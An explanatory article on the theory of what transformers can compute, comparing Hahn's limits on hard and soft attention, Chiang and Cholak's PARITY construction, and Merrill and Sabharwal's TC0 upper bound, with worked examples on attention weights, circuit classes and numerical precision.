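# Merrill and Sabharwal's limits on transformers compared with the results of Hahn, Chiang and others

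## Formal languages, circuit classes and three kinds of attention

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly every large language model. It takes a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words or single characters) and turns each into a vector, a list of numbers. A fixed number of layers then rewrite these vectors, each using an operation called attention to mix information from different positions. Theorists study what such a network can compute in principle, leaving aside how to train it. The central result, which Merrill and Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022), is that a transformer which answers in one pass, with numbers of modest precision, can solve only problems in TC0, a small class of highly parallel computations.

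Theorems in this field seem to contradict each other because researchers use the word "transformer" for different mathematical objects. In 2020 Michael Hahn proved that transformers cannot recognize PARITY, the set of bit strings with an odd number of 1s, but in 2022 David Chiang and Peter Cholak constructed a transformer that recognizes it. Merrill and Sabharwal's bound places transformers inside TC0, yet Jorge Pérez, Pablo Barceló and Javier Marinkovic had proved in 2021 that transformers are Turing-complete, meaning that they can carry out any computation a computer can. All four theorems are correct, and the different definitions account for the whole disagreement.

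### A transformer as a language recognizer

A formal language is a set of strings, and PARITY is one example. Strobl, Merrill and colleagues (2023), in *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?*, describe the usual way to make a transformer decide whether a string belongs to such a set. The input layer adds a vector for each symbol to a vector for its position. The hidden layers process these sums, and an output layer maps the final vector at one designated position, usually the last, to a number between 0 and 1. The network accepts the string if that number is at least 1/2, and it recognizes the language if it accepts exactly the strings in the set, at every length.

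Under this definition, a wrong answer on even one string disqualifies the network, but an output of 0.500001 counts as full acceptance.

An encoder reads the whole input at once and gives its answer. A decoder, the kind used in chatbots, lets each position attend only to itself and earlier positions, and it generates new tokens one at a time. It can therefore generate intermediate tokens and use them as input before giving its answer. The Turing-completeness theorem depends on this ability.

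Practitioners tend to object to "at every length", since every real model has a maximum input length. Strobl and colleagues reply that with a fixed maximum every language becomes finite, and many classes that theorists want to tell apart become identical. A big enough lookup table recognizes any finite language. They add that the maximum keeps growing, and that transformers in one experiment failed to learn PARITY on strings of only 2 to 50 bits. The argument about finite languages is convincing. The experiment is weaker support, because training can fail for reasons other than a limit on what the network could express. Merrill and Sabharwal acknowledge that their limits apply to "large enough" inputs, and that a transformer may solve the same problems easily when the input is short.

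Results in this field are either upper bounds or lower bounds. An upper bound proves that transformers of a certain description can solve nothing outside a class, but does not show whether they can solve everything inside it. A lower bound proves that they can solve everything in a class, or one given problem, but only in the sense that suitable weights exist. An upper bound for networks with unlimited precision also covers networks with 16-bit numbers, while a lower bound that needs unlimited precision may not hold for them.

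### What a head does with the scores 3, 3 and 1

Each layer contains several attention heads. For a given position, a head computes a score for every position it may attend to, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and returns the weighted average of the values at those positions. Theorists differ on how to model the conversion from scores to weights.

Suppose an attention head gives scores of 3, 3 and 1 to three positions that hold the bits 1, 0 and 1. Under unique hard attention, the head reads only the position with the highest score. Two positions tie here, so a fixed rule must choose between them. If the rule picks the leftmost, the weights are 1, 0 and 0, and the head returns 1. Under average-hard attention, the head averages equally over all tied positions, so the weights are 1/2, 1/2 and 0, and the head returns 0.5. Softmax attention, the kind in real transformers, makes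 each weight proportional to e raised to the score, so no weight is exactly zero. The weights here are about 0.468, 0.468 and 0.063, and the head returns about 0.53.

If all three scores are equal, an average-hard or softmax head returns 2/3, the share of 1s in the string. The next part of the network can then decide MAJORITY, the language of bit strings in which more than half of the bits are 1s, by comparing this number with 1/2. A unique hard head returns only one bit, with no information about the rest. Most of the gap between the published theorems comes from this difference in the ability to count.

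Average-hard attention is the limit that softmax approaches as the gaps between scores widen. Multiplying the scores in the example by ten reduces the third weight to about a billionth. Merrill and others argued in 2021 that this makes average-hard attention a realistic approximation of trained transformers. The terms differ between papers. Hahn uses "hard attention" to mean unique hard attention, while Pérez and his co-authors use the same term for average-hard attention, which Merrill's papers call "saturated".

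### Circuits of fixed depth

A transformer passes its input through the same number of layers whether the input has ten tokens or a hundred thousand. It therefore does much of its work in parallel and few steps in sequence, which makes it natural to compare it with a Boolean circuit. In a circuit, input bits feed into gates, gates feed into further gates, and the last gate gives the answer. The size of a circuit is its number of gates, and its depth is the longest path from an input to the output. Each circuit handles only one input length, so a language needs a circuit family, with one circuit for each length n.

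AC0 is the class of problems solvable by constant-depth, polynomial-size circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates, where AND and OR gates may take any number of inputs. TC0 also allows majority (threshold) gates, which test whether at least, or at most, k of their inputs are 1. NC1 limits gates to two inputs but lets the depth grow in proportion to log n.

PARITY shows how the three classes differ. An NC1 circuit combines the bits in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on, which takes ten rounds for 1,024 bits. A TC0 circuit tests, for every odd number k up to n, whether at least k and at most k of the bits are 1. It joins each pair of tests with an AND and feeds all the ANDs into one OR. This takes three layers of gates however long the string is, and roughly 3n/2 gates. Furst, Saxe and Sipser proved in 1984 that PARITY lies outside AC0, so no constant-depth, polynomial-size circuits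 of AND, OR and NOT gates can compute it. TC0 also contains sorting, integer multiplication and integer division.

So far, the circuits in a family need not be related to one another, so a family can recognize even an undecidable language. For example, if we number all computer programs, we can define the language that consists of the strings of n 1s for which program n eventually halts. No algorithm can decide this language, because none can decide which programs halt. But a circuit family can recognize it. If program n halts, the circuit for length n is a single AND of all its inputs, which accepts only the string of n 1s. If program n runs forever, the circuit always answers no. These circuits are simple enough that the family is in AC0, but no algorithm can choose the right circuit for every length.

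Theorists exclude undecidable languages from circuit classes by requiring uniformity, which means that one simple procedure must generate the circuits for all input lengths. Under logspace uniformity, the procedure may use memory proportional to log n, where n is the input length. Under DLOGTIME uniformity, which is stricter, it must compute the properties of individual gates and wires in time proportional to log n. Merrill and Sabharwal wanted a uniform bound because a non-uniform class that contains undecidable languages cannot be compared with ordinary classes such as P, the problems solvable in polynomial time.

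### Five test languages

PARITY and MAJORITY are in TC0 but not in AC0. The same is true of the languages of balanced brackets, in which every opening bracket has a matching closing bracket in the right order. The version with k types of bracket is called DYCK-k. These languages distinguish networks that can count from those that cannot.

Researchers use two harder languages to study the region above TC0. One is Boolean formula evaluation, which means deciding whether an expression such as (1 AND 0) OR 1 is true. The other is composing permutations of five objects, for example to decide whether a long list of shuffles returns each of five cups to its starting position. Both problems are complete for NC1, so a TC0 circuit family for either would yield one for every problem in NC1.

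The cup task seems easy. A program can solve it by reading the list once and remembering which of the 120 arrangements is current. That makes it a regular language, the simplest kind in the usual ranking of languages by grammar, below balanced brackets. The order is reversed for circuits of fixed depth, because balanced brackets are in TC0 and the cup task probably isn't. Strobl and colleagues point out a similar problem in phrases like "the child of the enemy of Ann", where each relation rearranges the possible referents.

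### Proved and conjectured separations

PARITY is in TC0 but not in AC0, so AC0 is provably smaller than TC0. TC0 lies within NC1, NC1 within L (the problems solvable with memory proportional to log n), and L within P. Theorists commonly believe that each of these classes is larger than the one before it, but no one has proved that any of them differ.

The limits on transformers differ in certainty in the same way. The proof that unique hard attention cannot handle PARITY is unconditional. The proof that a log-precision transformer (one whose numbers have a number of bits proportional to log n) cannot track the five cups assumes that TC0 ≠ NC1. The proof that it cannot decide whether an arbitrary context-free grammar generates a given string assumes that TC0 ≠ P. This last assumption is the safest, because either TC0 ≠ NC1 or L ≠ P would imply it. Eric Allender proved unconditionally in 1999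 that computing the permanent of a matrix, which is the determinant without its minus signs, lies outside DLOGTIME-uniform TC0.

These statements need a date because complexity theory moved quickly in autumn 2026. In August, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) still listed TC0 versus P as open, so nobody had yet proved TC0 ≠ NC1 or L ≠ P. OpenAI then released a large batch of mathematics. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow's selection from it, the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), includes a proof that randomness does not let machines with logarithmic memory solve more problems, but no title in the selection concerns either separation.

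In late November Anthropic and OpenAI each proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP, which means that no polynomial-size circuit can compute the permanent using only additions and multiplications. In a blog post, Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Fortnow explained that algebraic circuits may be much weaker than Boolean ones and that the proof gives no technique for separating the traditional classes. On 3 December, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), he wrote that he saw no good approach to P versus NP. TC0 versus NC1 and L versus P therefore still appear to be open.

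Widely held conjectures sometimes turn out to be false. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) reports that he cut his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after the two companies refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture about how much time any algorithm needs to solve satisfiability problems. He raised it to 96% after VP ≠ VNP was proved. If TC0 turned out to equal NC1, Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem would remain true but would no longer rule out the cups.

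### A shared map

The survey by Lena Strobl, William Merrill, Gail Weiss, David Chiang and Dana Angluin is the best guide to how the theorems fit together, and it was written in part by people who proved the seemingly opposed results. Chiang has since published his own proof that log-precision transformers stay within TC0.

They list ten choices that could change a theorem. Three concern the overall design: whether the transformer is an encoder, a decoder or both; what counts as recognizing a string; and what counts as generating one, and after how many intermediate steps. Five concern the inside of the network: how positions are encoded, which kind of attention is used, whether masking hides later or earlier positions, whether and in what form there is layer normalization (a rescaling of each vector), and where in a layer it is applied. The last two are numerical precision and whether the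 weights, or even their number, may depend on the input length.

Angluin, Chiang and Andy Yang studied unique hard attention in which each position attends only to strictly earlier ones. Without position encodings, these transformers recognize exactly the star-free languages, which are those definable by a first-order formula about the order of symbols, such as "every a comes before every b". If each position can also attend to itself, the transformers recognize only some of these languages.

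Strobl and colleagues sort transformers into three levels of expressive power. Encoders with unique hard attention recognize only languages in AC0, as Yiding Hao, Angluin and Robert Frank proved in 2022. Encoders with average-hard or softmax attention can count, and they appear to lie between AC0 and TC0. Decoders with intermediate steps are as powerful as Turing machines if the number of steps is unlimited.

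Later work complicates the middle level. Kolaitis and Sengupta report a theorem by Li and colleagues (2024) that softmax transformers with a constant number of bits per number are limited to AC0, even with about log n intermediate steps. With so few bits, a head that spreads its attention evenly over a long string rounds every weight down to zero and can no longer count. The level therefore depends on the precision as well as the kind of attention. At the top level, Jiang and colleagues (2026) extended Turing-completeness from average-hard to softmax attention.

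| Attention | Precision or other condition | Intermediate steps | Result | Proved by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unique hard | any real numbers | none | cannot recognize PARITY | Hahn |
| Unique hard | any rational numbers | none | within AC0 | Hao, Angluin and Frank |
| Softmax | constant number of bits | up to about log n | within AC0 | Li and colleagues |
| Softmax | position i encoded by i/n and (−1)^i | none | recognizes PARITY | Chiang and Cholak |
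| Softmax | log precision | none | within logspace-uniform TC0 | Merrill and Sabharwal |
| Average-hard | log precision | polynomially many | exactly P | Merrill and Sabharwal, in 2024 |
| Average-hard | unlimited | unlimited | Turing-complete | Pérez, Barceló and Marinkovic |
| Softmax | log precision | unlimited | Turing-complete | Jiang and colleagues |

A class of transformers can lie within a circuit class without equalling it. For example, Barceló and co-authors found languages in AC0 that no transformer with unique hard attention recognizes. Li and colleagues showed that transformers can recognize every language in AC0 at constant precision and every language in TC0 at log precision, but only by letting the vectors grow longer with the input. This amounts to using a different network for every input length, which Strobl and colleagues consider a more serious departure from practice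 than letting the weights vary. They also found no theorem that clearly separates average-hard from softmax attention.

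## Hard and soft attention: Hahn's limits and Chiang and Cholak's answer

PARITY is a hard test for a network that must select which inputs to attend to, because flipping any single bit changes the right answer. In *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, Hahn (2019; journal version 2020) used this property to prove a strong limit and a much weaker one. No transformer with unique hard attention recognizes PARITY. With softmax attention, a transformer may get every string right, but its confidence must fall as the strings get longer.

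### How a few fixed bits capture every head

A unique hard head reads a single position, so an opponent who controls a few input bits can try to set them so that the head attends to one of them, whatever the rest of the string contains. Hahn proved that this works against all the heads at once. For any such transformer and any fraction C below 1, there is a constant c such that, for every long enough input length n, the opponent can fix some bits, leave at least Cn free, and make the output depend on at most c of the free bits. With C = 0.9, fixing at most a tenth of the string is enough to make the output independent of nearly all the rest.

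The proof removes the layers one at a time, starting from the bottom. For a first-layer head at position i, if the bit at i is known, every other position has a best score it could reach by holding either a 0 or a 1. Hahn ranks the positions by that best score. If one of the top k positions already holds the bit that gives its best score, no position ranked lower can beat it, so the head can read at most k different positions. The opponent must give every head such a position while fixing few bits.

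With H heads at each of n positions, fixing a separate bit for each head would leave no bits free. But some bits rank high for very many heads, and fixing one of these settles many heads at once. Once the opponent has fixed them, each remaining bit matters to only a bounded number of unsettled heads. Hahn then fixes a small random share of the remaining bits. For any one head, the chance that none of its top k positions receives the right bit falls exponentially as k grows. Each head's failure depends on only a bounded number of others, so the Lovász Local Lemma, a result from probability theory, guarantees that some choice of bits settles every head. The required k is the same for all input lengths.

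Each vector above the first layer now depends on at most 2kH + 1 bits, which are the position's own bit and k candidates for each head and each value of that bit. Because the first layer's output depends on so few bits, Hahn removes that layer and repeats the argument on the second. In a two-layer network, fixing about 5% of the bits per layer leaves about 90% free. The number of bits that can still matter grows very quickly with depth, but the depth is constant, so the number doesn't grow with the length of the input.

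The network cannot compute PARITY, because flipping a bit it ignores changes the right answer but not the output, so it is wrong on half of the strings that fit the fixed pattern. For balanced brackets, Hahn starts by setting the first fifth of the string to opening brackets and the last fifth to closing ones. The free brackets in the middle still determine whether the string is balanced, but the output depends on only a few of them. The proof assumes nothing about the activation functions, the size of the weights or the numerical precision.

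The theorem also applies to networks that recognize 1\*, the set of strings without any 0s, but it doesn't rule them out. One head can look for a 0, and the network rejects the string if the head finds one. The opponent can fix where that head attends only by placing a 0 in the string, and then "reject" is the right answer whatever the other bits are. Hahn's method can rule out a language only if the opponent can fix some constant share of the symbols without settling the answer. It can't rule out palindromes either, because a single mismatched pair settles the answer.

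### From AC0 to the star-free languages

Hao, Angluin and Frank (2022), in *Formal Language Recognition by Hard Attention Transformers*, extended the two failures to a general upper bound by proving that transformers with unique hard attention recognize only languages in AC0. Their proof is simpler than Hahn's. They rewrite the network so that each vector is a record of all the information that has reached it. The initial record holds a symbol, its position and the input length. Each layer appends the records selected by the H heads, which multiplies the record's length by H + 1. For a two-layer, one-head network processing 1,000 symbols from a binary alphabet, the final record takes 88 bits.

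In general, the record has a number of bits proportional to log n. A circuit of depth 3 and polynomial size can compute any function of so few bits by encoding its lookup table. Comparing all pairs of scores and selecting the leftmost maximum adds a constant number of layers. PARITY, MAJORITY and balanced brackets are outside AC0, so Hahn's results follow. The argument fails for average-hard attention because an average over an arbitrary subset of positions can take exponentially many values, too many to store in a record this short.

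Transformer encoders with unique hard attention cannot recognize every language in AC0, but Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2023) proved in *Logical Languages Accepted by Transformer Encoders with Hard Attention* that these encoders can recognize every regular language in AC0.

*Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* (Yang, Chiang and Angluin, 2023) proves the result in its title for networks in which each position sees only earlier ones. The proof uses linear temporal logic, whose formulas describe a position by what comes before or after it. The main operator is "since", which can require, for example, that only b's have occurred since the last #. An attention head checks this by reading the nearest earlier position that does not hold a b and testing whether it holds a #. Conversely, a transformer without position encodings can produce only finitely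 many different vectors, however long the input, and Yang and colleagues use this fact to translate the transformer back into a formula.

The equivalence let them import decades of results about the logic:

- Brackets nested at most two deep are within reach, although unrestricted brackets are not. The network marks every opening bracket that a closing one follows directly, along with its partner, and checks that the unmarked brackets alternate.
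- If a position can also attend to itself, the network can no longer tell one a from two a's in a row. It loses the language of strings such as ababab.
- Sine-wave position encodings with rational frequencies extend the class to all regular languages in AC0, including the strings of a's of even length. PARITY stays out of reach, because knowing whether a position is even does not help to count the 1s.
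- Every additional layer makes new languages recognizable.

Yang and colleagues defend unique hard attention as realistic partly because it fails on PARITY, which trained transformers also fail to learn. This defence is weak because unique hard attention also fails on MAJORITY, which transformers did learn in experiments cited by Strobl and colleagues.

### The influence of one symbol under softmax

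Softmax attention gives every position some weight, and no choice of input symbols can make a head ignore the rest of the string, so Hahn used a different argument for this case. If the vectors in a network have bounded size, so do the attention scores, and each position in a string of n symbols gets a share of the weight at most proportional to 1/n. For example, when all scores lie between −1 and 1, no position in a string of 1,000 symbols gets more than 0.0074 of the weight. Changing one symbol therefore changes the attention output at other positions by at most a constant divided by n. Later layers multiply this change by further constants, but the number of layers is fixed, so changing any symbol except the last moves the final vector by only O(1/n).

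This lemma needs the position encodings to be bounded, the weights to be the same for every input length, and the other components of the network to be Lipschitz-continuous. A function is Lipschitz-continuous if, for some constant K, changing the input by any amount changes the output by at most K times that amount.

Hahn applied the lemma to a prediction task. A simple automaton emits random bits and may stop only when the number of 1s so far is even, and the transformer must predict the next symbol, including the stop. Two prefixes that differ in one bit require different predictions, but the network's final vectors for them get closer as n grows. Its cross-entropy, a measure of how little probability it gives to the right answers, rises to that of a predictor that ignores the prefix. For balanced brackets, Hahn needed two types of bracket, so that the type of the next closing bracket can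 depend on a single distant symbol. The transformer ends up guessing between the types.

The result limits a network's confidence but not its accuracy. A network that gives odd strings a probability of 0.50001 and even strings 0.49999 classifies every string correctly, even though its cross-entropy is almost 1 bit per string, about the same as if it gave every string a probability of 0.5.

Hahn did not prove that softmax transformers cannot evaluate Boolean formulas with perfect accuracy, and he explained that such a proof would separate NC1 from LTC0, a restricted form of TC0. Complexity theorists had long conjectured that separation but had not been able to prove it. Merrill and Sabharwal later avoided this obstacle by assuming that TC0 ≠ NC1. The obstacle did not apply to PARITY, and the claim that softmax transformers cannot recognize PARITY with perfect accuracy turned out to be false.

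### A two-layer transformer for PARITY

Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, wrote down the weights of a softmax transformer that recognizes PARITY at every length. It has two layers, two heads per layer, and vectors of nine numbers. A start token is added at position 0, and the transformer gives its answer there at the end. The length n includes this token, so a string of three bits has n = 4. The encoding of position i consists of i/n and either +1 if i is even or −1 if i is odd. Let k be the number of 1s in the string.

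The first layer counts the 1s, using only one of its two heads. That head gives every position the same score, so it returns the fraction of positions that hold a 1, k/n. It also averages an indicator for the start token, which gives 1/n.

The feedforward part of the layer, which processes each position separately, then marks position k. At position i it computes

[max(0, k−i−1) − 2·max(0, k−i) + max(0, k−i+1)] / n.

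This equals 1/n when i = k and 0 at every other position. The number of 1s is therefore odd exactly when the marked position is odd.

In the second layer the start token looks for the mark with both heads. One gives odd positions a score of c and even positions −c, where c is any positive constant, and the other does the reverse. The network subtracts what the second head finds from what the first finds. If the mark is at an odd position, the first head gives it more weight and the difference is positive. Here are the values for the string 111, with c = 1:

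| Position | Symbol | Mark | Weight from the head favouring odd positions | Weight from the head favouring even positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | start token | 0 | 0.060 | 0.440 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.440 | 0.060 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.060 | 0.440 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.440 | 0.060 |

The first head returns 0.25 × 0.440 = 0.110 and the second 0.25 × 0.060 = 0.015, a difference of about 0.095. For every even n, the difference is 2·tanh(c)/n² when k is odd and −2·tanh(c)/n² when k is even. For odd n, the formula is more complicated because the numbers of odd and even positions differ, but the sign is still correct. A sigmoid turns the difference into a probability, which exceeds 1/2 exactly when k is odd.

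With c = 1 and k odd, the probability is about 0.524 at n = 4 and 0.50004 at n = 100. Its distance from 0.5 shrinks in proportion to 1/n², faster than Hahn's lemma requires. In standard 16-bit floating point, 0.50004 rounds to 0.5. Chiang and Cholak ran the network on strings of up to 1,000 bits and found perfect accuracy, with cross-entropy approaching 1 bit.

### Restoring the confidence

Layer normalization subtracts from each vector the mean of its entries and divides by the square root of their variance plus a small constant ε. If ε = 0, it scales even a tiny vector up to a fixed size. Chiang and Cholak first store every number together with its negative, so the mean is always zero and the subtraction has no effect. They then add a layer that keeps only the final difference s and its negative −s, and sets the other entries to zero. Normalization turns s into √(d/2) or −√(d/2), depending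 only on the sign of s, where d is the length of the vector. The output layer can multiply this by any constant, which brings the cross-entropy arbitrarily close to zero at every input length. The same method works for any language that a transformer with such normalization recognizes.

Chiang and Cholak's construction does not contradict Hahn's lemma, because it uses layer normalization with ε = 0, which is not Lipschitz-continuous: near zero, a tiny change in the input can flip the output from one large value to another. In practice, programmers set ε above zero to avoid numerical problems, and the lemma then applies. With the common value of 0.00001, one normalization can enlarge a number at most 316-fold, and no fixed factor can offset the shrinking of a signal that falls as 1/n². In the experiments, normalization with ε above zero lowered the cross-entropy, but it still rose towards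 1 bit on longer strings.

Chiang and Cholak concluded that cross-entropy is a poor measure of expressivity because it depends on such details. But the weak signal did affect training. They tested this on FIRST, the set of bit strings that begin with a 1, which a network can recognize by reading only one position. They trained transformers on strings of length 10, 30, 100 or 300 and tested them on length 1,000. None reached perfect accuracy, and those trained on length 10 did hardly better than chance.

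The likely cause is that attention to the first position gets diluted as strings get longer. If the first position scores 3 points above all the others, it gets 69% of the attention in a string of 10 symbols but only 2% in a string of 1,000, where noise from the other positions can obscure its signal. Training on short strings never pushes the score any higher. Chiang and Cholak fixed this by multiplying all attention scores by log n. A one-point lead before scaling then gives the first position just over half of the attention at any length. With this change, the transformers trained on each of the four lengths classified the long strings perfectly.

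They also tried the scaling on English-to-Vietnamese translation. When they trained on sentences of at most 20 tokens and tested on longer ones, the scaling raised the BLEU score, a standard measure of translation quality, from 11.4 to 12.4. It made no significant difference when training and test sentences had the same range of lengths. The scaling fixed the problem with FIRST, but no transformer learned PARITY under any setting they tried.

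### How far average-hard attention stands in for softmax

Average-hard and softmax attention can recognize MAJORITY, which requires counting, but unique hard attention cannot. Hao and colleagues showed that average-hard attention can also do everything unique hard attention can. Subtracting from each score a tiny amount that grows with the position is enough, because it prevents ties.

It is less obvious whether softmax can do the same, because it only approaches average-hard attention as the gaps between scores widen. In *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2024) worked out how much one must multiply the scores for an input of length n. They wanted more than a bare majority of probability because if one part of a network produces answers that differ by only 1/n, a later part that needs clear 0s and 1s cannot use them.

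Soft attention can imitate masked unique hard attention if the scores are multiplied by a number proportional to n. If a head must find the latest position that meets some condition, the construction gives each position that meets it one point and adds a bonus of j/(2n) to every position j, so that later positions win ties. Multiplying by 6n puts neighbouring positions 3 points apart and keeps the total error from the wrong positions below 0.2. A feedforward network then rounds the result to exactly 0 or 1, so errors do not build up from layer to layer. Scaling by log n sufficed for FIRST because the right position led by a fixed margin, whereas here neighbours differ by only 1/(2n) before scaling.

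The same factor of n, with position encodings that grow as n², is enough to express a logic that can count and compare. This logic can define MAJORITY and also PARITY, because the number of 1s is odd exactly when no position has as many 1s before it as at or after it. The resulting network keeps a fixed gap between acceptance and rejection, unlike Chiang and Cholak's.

Average-hard attention in general needs a larger scaling factor, because its averages can take too many values for rounding to remove the approximation error. The required factor depends on the smallest gap between the best score and the next. If the gap shrinks as 1/n^k for input length n, as it does for small k in most published constructions, Yang and colleagues need a factor of about n^k · log n to match the original network closely. For balanced brackets of several types, the construction they discuss has k = 3. Ignoring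 constants, that means multiplying the scores by about seven billion for an input of 1,000 tokens, compared with about seven under the scaling that Chiang and Cholak tested.

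## Precision, uniformity and depth in the Merrill–Sabharwal bound

Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer recognizes only languages in TC0 if it has a fixed number of layers and its numbers have at most about log n bits. This upper bound holds for any attention function, so it applies to both average-hard and softmax attention.

Merrill, Sabharwal and Noah Smith first placed transformers with average-hard attention in non-uniform TC0, which allows unrelated circuits for different input lengths. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* extended the bound to softmax attention and tightened it to logspace-uniform TC0. *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) then tightened it to DLOGTIME-uniform TC0. Stricter uniformity leaves fewer languages in the class, so each version rules out at least as much as the one before.

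### The circuit for one layer

The proof replaces each part of the network with a small circuit. Each position's vector has at most c log n bits for some constant c, so the depth-3 circuits that Hao and colleagues used as lookup tables work here too. If n is 1,024 and each vector has only 10 bits, the attention score for a pair of positions depends on 20 bits, so its table has n² rows, or about a million.

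A lookup table cannot add up contributions from all n positions, because the sum depends on too many bits. For this the circuit needs threshold gates, which can add n numbers of log n bits in some constant depth D. The circuit for one layer works as follows:

1. Compute the score for every pair of positions, including the exponential in softmax (depth 3).
2. For each position, add up its scores (depth D).
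3. Divide each score by that sum and multiply the result by the vector it applies to (depth 3).
4. Add up the weighted vectors (depth D).
5. Combine the outputs of the heads with the position's own vector, which covers the feedforward network and layer normalization (depth 3).

Each layer therefore takes depth 9 + 2D and the input layer adds 3, so a transformer with L layers becomes a circuit of depth 3 + (9 + 2D)L, whatever the input length. A unique hard attention head copies a single vector rather than summing several, so AND, OR and NOT gates were enough for Hao and colleagues.

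### From existing circuits to generated ones

So far the argument shows only that suitable circuits exist. To make the bound uniform, Merrill and Sabharwal also assume that a machine with memory proportional to log n can compute the functions inside the network. Such a machine can then print the whole circuit. It counts through the rows of each lookup table in binary, computes each entry and prints the matching gates. It also pads circuits of the same kind to the same size, so that it can calculate the index of any gate it connects instead of storing a list of indices.

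Under DLOGTIME uniformity, the procedure has only about log n steps to answer each question about a gate or wire, which is too few to print the circuit. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this by giving every component a block of gates whose size is a power of two. If each block has 1,024 gates, the last ten bits of a gate's number give its place in the block, and the remaining bits identify the block.

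The languages in DLOGTIME-uniform TC0 are exactly those definable in first-order logic with majority quantifiers, so every log-precision transformer has an equivalent sentence in this logic. Besides "for every position" and "for some position", the logic includes the quantifier "for at least half of the positions". It can define the strings of a's followed by an equal number of b's: at least half of the positions hold an a, at least half hold a b, and no b comes before an a. Merrill and Sabharwal doubt that every sentence in the logic has an equivalent transformer, and conjecture that sentences with at most two levels of nested quantifiers are enough to describe any transformer.

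Integer division is among the hardest problems in the class. Simple first-order formulas can therefore turn any input to a transformer into two integers such that one particular bit of their quotient equals the transformer's yes-or-no answer.

### Which problems lie outside

In the table below, the assumption behind each exclusion gets weaker from row to row, and the last row needs none.

| Problem | Assumption needed to exclude it |
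|---|---|
| Evaluating Boolean formulas; tracking the five cups | TC0 ≠ NC1 |
| Deciding whether a path connects two nodes of an undirected graph | TC0 ≠ L |
| Solving linear equations with non-negative numbers; checking whether a set of "if A and B, then C" rules is consistent | TC0 ≠ P |
| Deciding whether some assignment makes a Boolean formula with variables true | TC0 ≠ NP |
| Computing the permanent of a matrix | none, for DLOGTIME-uniform TC0 |

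Merrill and Sabharwal list the problem as solving the linear equations Ax = b, but the version that is complete for P requires a solution with no negative entries. Fast parallel algorithms exist for the version without this requirement, so showing that transformers can't solve it takes a stronger assumption than TC0 ≠ P.

Allender's theorem concerns DLOGTIME-uniform circuits, so *The Parallelism Tradeoff* could exclude the permanent only under an assumption. The later paper established tighter uniformity, which made that assumption unnecessary.

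Chiang (2024), in *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0*, uses Boolean formulas to illustrate what transformers can and cannot compute. Transformers can check whether a formula is well formed, which comes down to matching brackets, but if TC0 ≠ NC1, they cannot determine whether it is true.

Merrill and Sabharwal also propose a broader interpretation, the "parallelism tradeoff", which they call speculative. Transformers are easy to train at massive scale because they do so much in parallel, but this also keeps them inside TC0. Any equally parallel architecture might have similar limits, and scaling up such models would then have an inherent weakness. They also mention that the limits could instead help learning by narrowing the range of functions that training has to search, though they had no evidence for this.

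### Why log n bits

A constant number of bits is too few for counting over long strings, because small attention weights round to zero. With 10 bits after the binary point, the smallest positive number is 1/1,024. If a head spreads its attention evenly over 4,096 positions, each weight is 1/4,096, which rounds to zero.

This example uses fixed-point numbers. Floating-point numbers store an exponent separately and can represent much smaller weights. Merrill and Sabharwal calculate that p bits allow nonzero weights on at most 2^(2^p) positions, so spreading attention evenly over n positions needs only about log log n bits. By their formulas, a transformer can spread attention evenly over 2^26 tokens (about 67 million) in the standard 16-bit format and 2^134 in bfloat16, but only about 2,048 in an 8-bit format.

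The stronger reason for choosing log n bits of precision is that a network needs that many to tell n positions apart or to point from one to another. Log n bits are still too few to store the whole input in one vector, so the network has to spread its computation over many positions, as real transformers do.

A network may be able to represent each weight but not add them up correctly. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, point out that bfloat16 has no number between 256 and 258. If a program adds up 1s and rounds after every addition, the total gets stuck at 256. The softmax denominator for 1,000 positions, each with a score of zero, would be 256 instead of 1,000. Many real systems add in 32-bit floating point, where the total gets stuck only at about 17 million.

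### Whether the order of rounding explains the fixed-precision results

Theorists have found three different ceilings for transformers with a constant number of bits, and they disagree about when to round.

In *Tighter Bounds on the Expressivity of Transformer Encoders*, Chiang, Cholak and Pillay (2023) assume that the network computes each average exactly and rounds only the result. This lets an attention head take a majority vote with very few bits. If each 1 in the string contributes the smallest representable positive number, u, and each 0 contributes nothing, the exact average is u times the share of 1s, which rounds to u if the share is above one half and to 0 if it is below.

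Chiang and colleagues proved that a logic with counting can define every language such transformers recognize. Its formulas can compare how many positions have various properties, so the logic can define MAJORITY, which is outside AC0. But the formulas can test a position only by its remainder after division by a fixed number, and they cannot express that one position comes before another. If M is a common multiple of all the divisors in a formula, swapping the symbols at positions 1 and M + 1 does not change whether the formula is true. The logic therefore cannot define the set of strings in which all 0s come before all 1s, which AC0 circuits can easily recognize.

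Li and colleagues round after every addition and get an upper bound of AC0. They treat the running total as an automaton whose states are the finitely many representable numbers. Adding the same number to two totals never reverses their order, even after rounding. So repeating an input can't make the total cycle through several states, which it would have to do to track whether a count is odd or even, and automata without such cycles have AC0 circuits.

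The transformers in Li and Cotterell's *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models* (2025) also round at each step, but the upper bound on what they can recognize is much lower. They recognize exactly the languages definable in a logic whose only temporal operator is "at some earlier position". The automata for these languages never return to a state they have left. The transformers can recognize the strings that begin with a 1 but not those that end with a 1, because an automaton for the second language must return to earlier states as the latest symbol changes back and forth.

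| Result | Rounding of sums | Length of vectors | Information about position | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chiang and colleagues | once, at the end | fixed | periodic encodings | counting logic, inside TC0 |
| Li and colleagues | after every addition | can grow polynomially | arbitrary encodings and masking | AC0 |
| Li and Cotterell | after every addition | fixed | masking only | logic of "earlier" |

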